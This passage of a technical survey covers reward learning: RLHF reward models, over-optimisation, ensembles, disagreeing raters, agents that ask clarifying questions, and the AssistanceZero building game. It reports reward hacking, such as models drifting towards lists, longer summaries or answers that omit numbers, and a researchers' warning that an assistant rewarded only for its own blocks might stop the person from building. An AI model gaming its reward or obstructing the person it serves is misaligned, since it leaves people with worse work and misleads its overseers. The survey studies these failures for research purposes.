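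In 2023 Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model of the human. They measured the difference between two rewards by comparing them number by number, and Skalse and Abate object to this measure. By that measure, a reward can be far from its double, although both rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward is very close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

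### Which errors a human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard model of human behaviour can contain without making the inferred reward unusable. They assume unlimited data and count a reward as usable if it still leads to the right policies in the environment where the robot learned it.

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
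|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Always optimal | None | None |

In the first row, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can find the best policy even if the person's mistakes follow a quite different formula, as long as the best action remains the most common one. A wrong β does even less harm, since it only rescales the rewards. The guarantee doesn't cover Alice, because on most days her most common action is the wrong one.

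Errors about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities are much more serious. However small the error, none of the three models guarantees the right answer, and the inferred reward can be at least half the maximum distance from the true one. An example is the owner whose rewards traded places when the observer used 0.9 instead of 0.8. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising, because engineers often choose this number fairly arbitrarily. The problem is also likely in practice, since all three models assume a constant discount factor and psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

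They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects on the inferred reward under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who barely care which option they choose. With β = 1, an owner for whom two trips are 0.01 points better makes two trips 50.25% of the time, and an owner with the opposite preference does so 49.75%. A slight miscount makes one look like the other. The distance measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats this as a complete failure, although neither owner would much mind the result.

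### Acting on what remains uncertain

A robot may have to act before anyone can tell which reward is the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across them. Most current methods pick one fitting reward and treat it as the true one.

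In their example, a simulated person likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The program has to estimate how much more this person would enjoy always steering right on a certain road than always steering left, using six pieces of evidence, some demonstrations and some comparisons. Across all the rewards that fit the evidence, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The program returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

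The true value was 0.39, so the midpoint was fairly close. The range is more informative than the midpoint because it includes both positive and negative numbers, which means the evidence doesn't show which direction the person prefers. A designer who sees this knows to collect more evidence. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that fit the evidence, which again requires the right model of the human.

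Similar limits apply to predicting an AI system from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that observers know the system's goal, that it acts optimally given its beliefs, and that these beliefs are correct for its training environment. Even then, its behaviour in training may not determine what it will do elsewhere, because observers don't know what it believes about new situations.

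In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. During training, 40% of patients had this level. All of them did well under treatment 1 and half did well under treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at this level, so the AI's beliefs about them could raise or lower this advantage by up to 0.6. The AI may believe treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so observers can't rule out either choice.

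Watching the system in more environments narrows the range. If observers know only that something about the environment has changed, they can't rule out any choice. The limits are wider if the system has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. For example, if the two goals agree at least 90% of the time when the patient does well, treatment 1 could seem worse by as much as 0.64. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its decisions as fair.

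### Whether there is one reward to find

All these results assume that a true reward exists. Skalse and Abate cite their earlier finding that no reward function can express certain natural preferences, including some that involve several goals or attitudes to risk. *The Specification Trap* makes a more radical objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function places all outcomes on a single scale. If Berlin was right, no such scale is correct, so better data can't reveal one.

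It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is unable to compare two options. A person who alternates between the quick and the quiet dishwasher cycle may be unable to compare them or may be indifferent. If the quick cycle were made slightly cheaper, an indifferent person would always choose it, while one who can't compare the two might keep alternating. But a Boltzmann-rational person who makes many mistakes would keep alternating too.

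Engineers can respond by keeping a separate score for each value and discarding only options that are worse than another option on some scores and better on none. *The Specification Trap* accepts that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the system must still choose among the remaining options by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. The paper's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against users' safety. Asking a person about every decision would be impractical at that scale. The objection is weaker for the household robot, which rarely faces such a conflict and could simply ask when it does. An arbitrary choice is also less troubling when all the remaining options are acceptable, and people often choose that way too.

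Values may also change because of the system that serves them. For example, designers might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. After years of relying on it, users may approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still satisfies the original definition, but this approval may no longer be what anyone meant by consent. *The Specification Trap* therefore recommends systems whose values keep developing through contact with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build them. Because such a system could influence which values it ends up with, it would also have to avoid the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found in learning processes that people can modify while they run.

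## Learned rewards in language models, from 2017

Nobody can write down a reward function for good answers to every question, so developers of language models usually learn one from people's choices between answers. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons in 2017 to train neural-network agents, and other researchers soon applied the method to text. Unlike Bayesian IRL, RLHF in its usual form does not represent uncertainty about the reward function.

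### From imitation to a learned reward

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, and so imitates many people at once. Developers then train it on good answers to sample prompts, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. This step is behaviour cloning, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word.

Next, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every answer y a score r(y). They assume the Bradley–Terry formula:

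P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that this is the Boltzmann model with β absorbed into the scale of r. If three raters in four prefer one answer, its best-fitting reward is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the other's. Fitting requires no planning, as with the rankings in Bayesian REX, but the human model is as simple as before. If length or a confident tone impresses raters, the fitted reward includes them as part of what raters want.

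In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual objective, which amounts to maximising

(expected reward) − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fine-tuned model)

The second term keeps the new model close to the fine-tuned one. The best policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the two answers above start out equally likely and λ = 1, the new model gives the preferred answer 75% of the time, which matches the raters. With λ = 0.2, the odds become 3⁵ to 1, and it gives that answer 99.6% of the time. A smaller λ also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward.

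The reward model is usually a point estimate, the set of network weights that makes the raters' choices most probable. A machine that will learn nothing more about the reward can plan with the posterior mean, so a single score per answer would be enough if it were that mean. However, the fitted model's score may be far from the mean for answers unlike any the raters saw, and reinforcement learning produces many such answers.

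### Over-optimisation

Treating the estimate as the objective leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This happens partly because selecting the highest-scoring answers favours those that the reward model overrates. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 4 answers is overrated by 1.0 on average, and the highest-scoring of 64 by about 2.3. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if the errors have variance v and no long tails, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any error that affects all the answers equally. This bound grows slowly with K, but reinforcement learning searches through far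 more than 64 answers. It also moves the language model towards kinds of answer on which nobody has checked the reward model.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. The researchers trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind as in training. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different copies scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

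Reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement. In some runs, the score from a larger, separate reward model fell even as the training objective improved. The penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model limits this but doesn't correct the reward, and it also limits real improvements.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but started from different random settings. The spread of their scores is a rough measure of uncertainty. Designers can train the language model on the mean score, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

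The reward models' scores need a common zero before they can be compared. Adding 10 points to a model's score for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so two models with identical preferences could give very different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that keeps the scores centred on zero.

They then used the reward models to pick the best of several Reddit summaries and compared each pick with a summary from the fine-tuned model. The pick was rated better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five from the same pretrained copy, and 90% with an ensemble of one from each of the five copies. The choice between mean, median and the cautious rules made little difference, though taking the lowest score was generally worse. The judge was a larger reward model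 trained on the same comparisons, and it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when a different language model was the judge, but this second judge revealed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

Ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same mistake, as all five reward models did in three tests. In the test on helpful conversation, the share of answers in list form rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of errors.

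Averaging J reward models, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, gives a mean score with an error variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², about the same as with 1.7 independent models, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models approach the best attainable result at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. The paper adds that in practice the models often start from the same pretrained model, so they may share biases.

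Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can separate the two cases. Afrin and Shihab show that one stronger judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes look like errors that all the members share. They suggest using two checks with unrelated weaknesses, such as a program that verifies the answer exactly and a separate judge.

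Reward models in an ensemble are especially likely to share an error when they come from the same pretrained model, when the raters were biased, or when an answer is so unusual that all the models extrapolate in the same direction. Shared errors may explain why, in 2022, Gleave and Irving did no better than random choice when they used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect next.

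### Bayesian output layers and penalties for doubt

A *Bayesian output layer* keeps a posterior over part of a single reward model. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of features z from a frozen network, and only the weights are uncertain. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with variance 1, a common approximation gives the uncertainty about an answer's reward as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = I + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

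where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. H records how much the compared answers differed in each feature. If they never differed in their use of lists, one unit of that feature contributes an uncertainty of 1. After 99 comparisons that differ by one unit in lists and nothing else, it contributes 1/√100 = 0.1. The layer can therefore express doubt about lists even when all the members of an ensemble would agree, provided that one of the fixed features represents them.

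Designers can then subtract a multiple of u from the score during training, the same kind of penalty that made the robot on the grid take the detour. As in the pot of gold example, the penalty also makes the language model less likely to give answers that are unfamiliar but good.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating u: a Bayesian output layer, an ensemble of small output networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of lightly retrained language models, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network and records how much the score varies. The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons, repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000, and tested the results on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They started from either general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or reward models already trained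 on about 26 million comparisons. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers didn't overlap. The main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small output networks on the dataset used for tuning. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already learned to judge answers. Most earlier studies had started from general models instead. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to the larger models' overconfidence.

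The study left out reinforcement learning in order to judge the uncertainty estimates on their own, so its results cover only existing answers. A method that does well on those could still be overconfident about the answers an optimiser finds by searching for high scores.

### Raters who want different things

All these methods assume that raters share one reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less.

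For example, suppose that leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to 80% of the raters, and including it is worth 20 points to the other 20%. Including it is then better on average, by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much. A reward model trained on this 80–20 split scores the answer without the grant higher, by ln 4, or about 1.4 points.

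With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove this for the ideal case of unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model. At the best fit, each answer's predicted Borda count equals its actual one, because otherwise slightly raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted Borda count rises with the score, so scores and actual Borda counts put the answers in the same order.

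This order can favour an answer that nobody wants. Suppose half the raters are first-time house buyers and half are accountants, and both groups compare four explanations of how a mortgage works.

| Explanation | Value to buyers | Value to accountants | Borda count | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full formulas | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vague summary | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
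| Vague summary with spelling mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.53 |

If the four responses start out equally likely and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the vague summary 99% of the time. That summary is worth 1 to everyone, whereas either of the first two explanations would be worth 5 on average, and a model that asked users which group they belonged to could achieve 10. More comparisons of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in its ranking. An ensemble wouldn't reveal the problem either, since every member would learn the same pattern.

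The vague summary wins only because everyone prefers it to its misspelled copy. Without the copy, the remaining three explanations would tie. Halpern and colleagues warn that this problem is likely with language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the accountants pretended to prefer the misspelled copy, all four explanations would tie.

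Developers often replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice before training, which hides the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% one. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of decisions about humanitarian aid, raises the similar concern that a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures could encode a rule that none of them holds.

Disagreement about the best answer is less worrying when several answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. Picking a single winner for these prompts discards alternatives that most annotators accepted.

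### Reward models that keep the differences

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a sign that something hidden affects the choices. Collecting more data tends to narrow the spread of an ensemble, but it doesn't remove this range, because people still disagree.

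The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not told which instruction each rater had followed, but the method detected the conflict. Many jailbreak prompts get a chatbot to break its safety rules by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the method is useful against them. Judging answers by the low end of their range of scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful reply.

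If anonymous raters split evenly between two answers, their comparisons don't show whether both halves feel strongly or everyone is nearly indifferent. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses the time each rater takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Under a linear model of preferences, this makes it possible to recover the raters' average preference without knowing who they are. In the Pell Grant example, such an average would favour including the grant.

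Other methods avoid averaging. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), all raters share a small set of basic reward functions, and each rater has a personal list of weights for combining them. Adding a new rater then requires only enough comparisons to estimate a few weights. *AllotNet* also combines several sets of weights, but uses known facts about the context to choose among them.

A *steerable* reward model adapts to a new preference without retraining. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built one that reads a few example comparisons along with the two answers it has to judge. Its output is a distribution over the probability z that a person with these preferences would choose the first answer:

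z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

Here μ is the mean of z, given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and τ measures confidence. With μ = 0.7, the standard deviation of z is 0.23 if τ = 3 and 0.08 if τ = 30. Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew.

The confidence τ partly reflects how Hong and colleagues designed the training. Their loss pulls the distribution towards a uniform one, less strongly when there are more examples. With the strongest pull they tried, the ideal prediction for a single training comparison is μ = 2/3 after one example and 17/18 after sixteen. It is sensible for confidence to grow with the number of examples if they all reflect one consistent preference, as the researchers assume. If the examples came from a mixture of buyers and accountants, having more of them would be a poor reason for confidence.

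### Doubt about what the present user wants

A steerable reward model still has to learn whose preferences apply, and even a user with familiar tastes may leave out details that matter. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask for missing details. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and can use the company's software. During training, the reward for a question was

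log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

averaged over the words of the goal. Saying nothing earns 0, and a distracting question can earn less than that. Across five different agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without questions. With a larger but untrained questioner it was 23.0%, at 2.6 questions per task, and with the trained one it was 27.3%, at 1.2 questions. When the researchers forced the system to ask more often, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, possibly because redundant exchanges distracted the agent.

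Telling the smallest agent at the start everything the customer wanted raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%, barely above the 17.8% it reached with the trained questioner. Most of its failures must therefore have had causes other than unclear goals.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one such cause, missing facts, in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*. If a customer asks for a later flight, only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number. In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the missing information concerned the outside world 89.1% of the time and the user's wishes 10.9%.

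Their system makes five guesses at the user's goal and, for each guess, estimates the probabilities of the possible next actions. It then splits the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

total = (disagreement between the guesses) + (average uncertainty within each guess)

Suppose the agent has two guesses about the customer's goal. If one guess makes it certain to book the 3 p.m. flight and the other makes it certain to book the 8 p.m. flight, all the uncertainty is about the goal, so the agent asks the customer. If both guesses leave it undecided between the same two actions, all the uncertainty is about the world, so it checks the airline's records. The total uncertainty is 0.69 in both cases, so a single confidence score would not distinguish them. When both kinds of uncertainty are large, the agent asks first, since the facts worth checking may depend on the goal.

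| Version of the agent | Success rate | Questions per task | Checks per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 17.4% | none | none | 28.9 |
| Questions only | 25.2% | 2.0 | none | 23.2 |
| Checks only | 22.9% | none | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Both, chosen by type of doubt | 28.2% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 21.3 |

The best earlier method scored 23.6% with 2.4 questions per task. With a stronger language model as the agent, the full system raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. Shared errors are again a weakness, because all five guesses come from the same language model. If that model never generates what the customer actually means, the guesses agree and the agent doesn't ask.

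Real people may also be less patient than simulated ones. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, compared a language model trained to ask questions with the same model before training, in 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a picture, described it to an assistant, and answered up to 15 questions before an image generator tried to reproduce the picture.

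Participants answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the baseline, and the trained assistant's descriptions and images were closer to the originals. Rounds took 440 seconds on average instead of 534, although people read and wrote more words in total because the questions were longer. Participants could see the picture throughout, so they always knew the right answer, whereas someone planning a holiday or an essay may not. In simulations, the assistant also tended to stop too early when it could decide how much to ask.

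### Written guidelines and measured doubt

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines for how their models should handle unclear requests. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should weigh the burden of asking against the harm of a wrong assumption, state its assumptions, and stay within the scope of action agreed with the user. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Claude should preferably continue by making choices that people can reverse, and should treat the moment before a destructive action as the best time to check with someone.

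These rules resemble what an ideal assistant would work out from the value of information. But a rule about ambiguous requests helps only if the model recognises them, which an instruction doesn't guarantee. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details from half the tasks in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev prompted five language models to rate how incomplete each request was, separately from their confidence in the next action, and to ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5.

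With the separate rating, a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise rose by 73% in the household, compared with a prompt that requested only a confidence score. The instruction's effect varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%. GPT-5.1's stated confidence also exceeded its actual success rate in every test. The longer prompt slightly reduced average success across all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

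When a prompt asks a model to rate its uncertainty, the number it gives may have little connection with how many goals would fit the user's request. Li and colleagues instead calculate uncertainty from the actions that different goals would lead to, which ties it more closely to what the agent is about to do. This is still not a posterior, because the five guesses about the goal get equal weight and the developers set the threshold for asking. Some researchers propose training language models in assistance games, so that the objective determines when they ask.

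## Solving assistance games at scale, from 2018

Training a language model in an assistance game requires a method for solving such games. For years, researchers could solve only those with a few possible goals, because the robot has to plan for what it might learn and the number of possible plans grows extremely fast.

### Why planning over beliefs is expensive

A robot's plan in an assistance game is an action now and a further plan for each action the person might take next. If the robot and the person each have three actions, there are 3 plans of one step, 81 of two steps and about 1.6 million of three steps. Which plan is best depends on the robot's belief about the goal, so the planner has to keep every plan that is best for some belief.

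Reducing the game to a single coordinator makes this much worse, because with ten goals the coordinator must also choose one of 59,049 rules for the person. Combined with the robot's three actions, these rules give the coordinator 177,147 choices at each step, so the number of two-step plans rises from 81 to about 10²¹.

Most of these rules make no sense, such as "if you want soup, make salad". In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed that the planner can ignore them. The person knows the goal and, in this model, also knows how the robot will respond. A planner that works backwards from the end of the task already has the value of every later robot plan under every goal, so it can calculate what the person would do. The value of a robot plan σ in state s, for a person with goal θ, is

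V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a_H of (expected value of V(σ′, s′, θ))

where σ′ is the part of the plan that follows the person's action a_H, and s′ is the next state. For example, the robot's plan may be to make soup if the person adds tomatoes and a sandwich if the person waits. Someone who wants soup gets 1 by adding tomatoes and 0 by waiting, so the planner knows that this person will add tomatoes.

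The planner now chooses only among the robot's own actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each planning step needs less computation by a factor equal to the number of rules, 59,049 in the example. Replacing the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions allows for mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends only on the action values.

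In a simulated kitchen with two ingredients, the old method took 4.4 seconds to plan for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.1 seconds for three recipes and 0.3 seconds for six. With three ingredients, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The largest game the researchers solved had about ten billion states, but the number of recipes stayed small.

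### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 in earlier work to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each location holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the house's blueprint. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each wrong one.

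Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the house, while adding decorations requires a lot. If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. So, leaving aside what it might learn by waiting, the assistant should place a block only when it is more than 50% sure.

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build houses from a blueprint, but it barely helped when the blueprint was hidden. A simulated person working alone took 200 building actions. The best PPO assistant reduced this only to 191 and built 7.2% of the house. The basic version's net contribution to the building was zero.

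Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to guess the house and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is noisy because it is shared, so it also depends on what the person does, and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are mistakes. An assistant that is right one time in ten loses 0.8 points per block on average, while one that does nothing loses none, so PPO learned to do almost nothing.

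The best PPO assistant received rewards only for blocks it placed, which reduced the noise. But this is no longer an assistance game, and the researchers warn that it could be dangerous. The assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Guessing the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning and can calculate the result of every move, but the assistant knows neither the house nor what the person will do next. Its network therefore has four outputs instead of AlphaZero's two:

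- the probability of choosing each of the assistant's possible actions
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- the probability of each kind of block at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The third output is the assistant's belief about the goal. It contains about 11,000 probabilities, one for each kind of block at each location, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action because the score is a sum over single blocks. Separate probabilities can't represent that a wall will be either all brick or all wood. However, the network makes a new prediction after every action, so it can change its forecast for the whole wall after the person places one brick.

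To choose an action, the assistant runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average return of action a in the simulations so far, π(a) is its probability according to the first output, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions together. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The search then draws the person's next action from the fourth output and uses the third to estimate the reward. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it takes the network's estimate of the remaining reward and updates the averages for every action that led there. The assistant mostly takes the action that the search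 tried most often.

The first output learns to copy the search's choices, and the second learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two learn from the actual house and the person's actual actions, which are available during training. A further term discourages large changes to the network's earlier house predictions, which otherwise tend to overfit to the latest houses. In a test without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%. The assistant was no help at all without a memory of earlier actions, which contain most of the evidence about the house.

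AssistanceZero, tested with the same simulated person as PPO, built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the first output, so the search is mainly a way to train a good policy.

### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that trains with an unrealistic simulated person may be useless to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, working alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player as the assistant in the other half. They compared eight human models, four of which are in the table. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts what people did, so lower is better.

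| Human model | Cross entropy for people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with tree search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. It builds much faster than people do and predicts their actions very badly. Behaviour cloning predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up. The piKL model starts from the cloned policy and uses search to favour actions that earn more reward. This brings its building speed close to that of people, and it still predicts their actions nearly as well as behaviour cloning does.

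The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated people it had not trained with. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with piKL models generally did best. The researchers trained the final assistant with the piKL model in the table.

### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others whose training was modeled on the usual stages for a language model. The *pretrained* assistant learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint. The *fine-tuned* assistant had the same training, then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. All three worked with the piKL model on houses not in the training data.

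| Assistant | House finished | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with 16 participants, each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had made a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

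The corrections are good evidence that the assistant uses people's actions to infer what they want, but the comparison with fine-tuning is less informative. The fine-tuned assistant was trained on only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could be trained with a simulated person for as long as the researchers liked. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by RLHF, the method they hope to replace. Raters would struggle to compare single actions in this game, because more than half of them are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

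The game also avoids much of the difficulty of real goals. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant was trained on the kinds of goals it was tested on. A person who wanted to build a ship would probably get worse help. The blueprint never changed, and it determined exactly how to score each block. The results therefore show that a very large number of goals need not be an obstacle if the goals have a regular structure that a network can learn.

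### What two learners can guarantee

AssistanceZero needs a model of the person before training starts, and there is no proven guarantee of how close its policy comes to the best possible one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), provides a guarantee for a simpler game in which the two players learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both then see their shared reward, a number between 0 and 1.

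Suppose that the person can press one of five buttons, the assistant has five possible responses, and there are ten possible preferences. A joint policy specifies a button for each preference and a response for each button, so there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, joint policies. *Assistance regret* compares the players' results with the best of these:

α × (total reward of the best joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward the players received)

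If α is 1, the comparison is with the full reward of the best joint policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best joint policy earns 0.9 per round, for example, they guarantee that the players' average reward will eventually be at least about 0.57.

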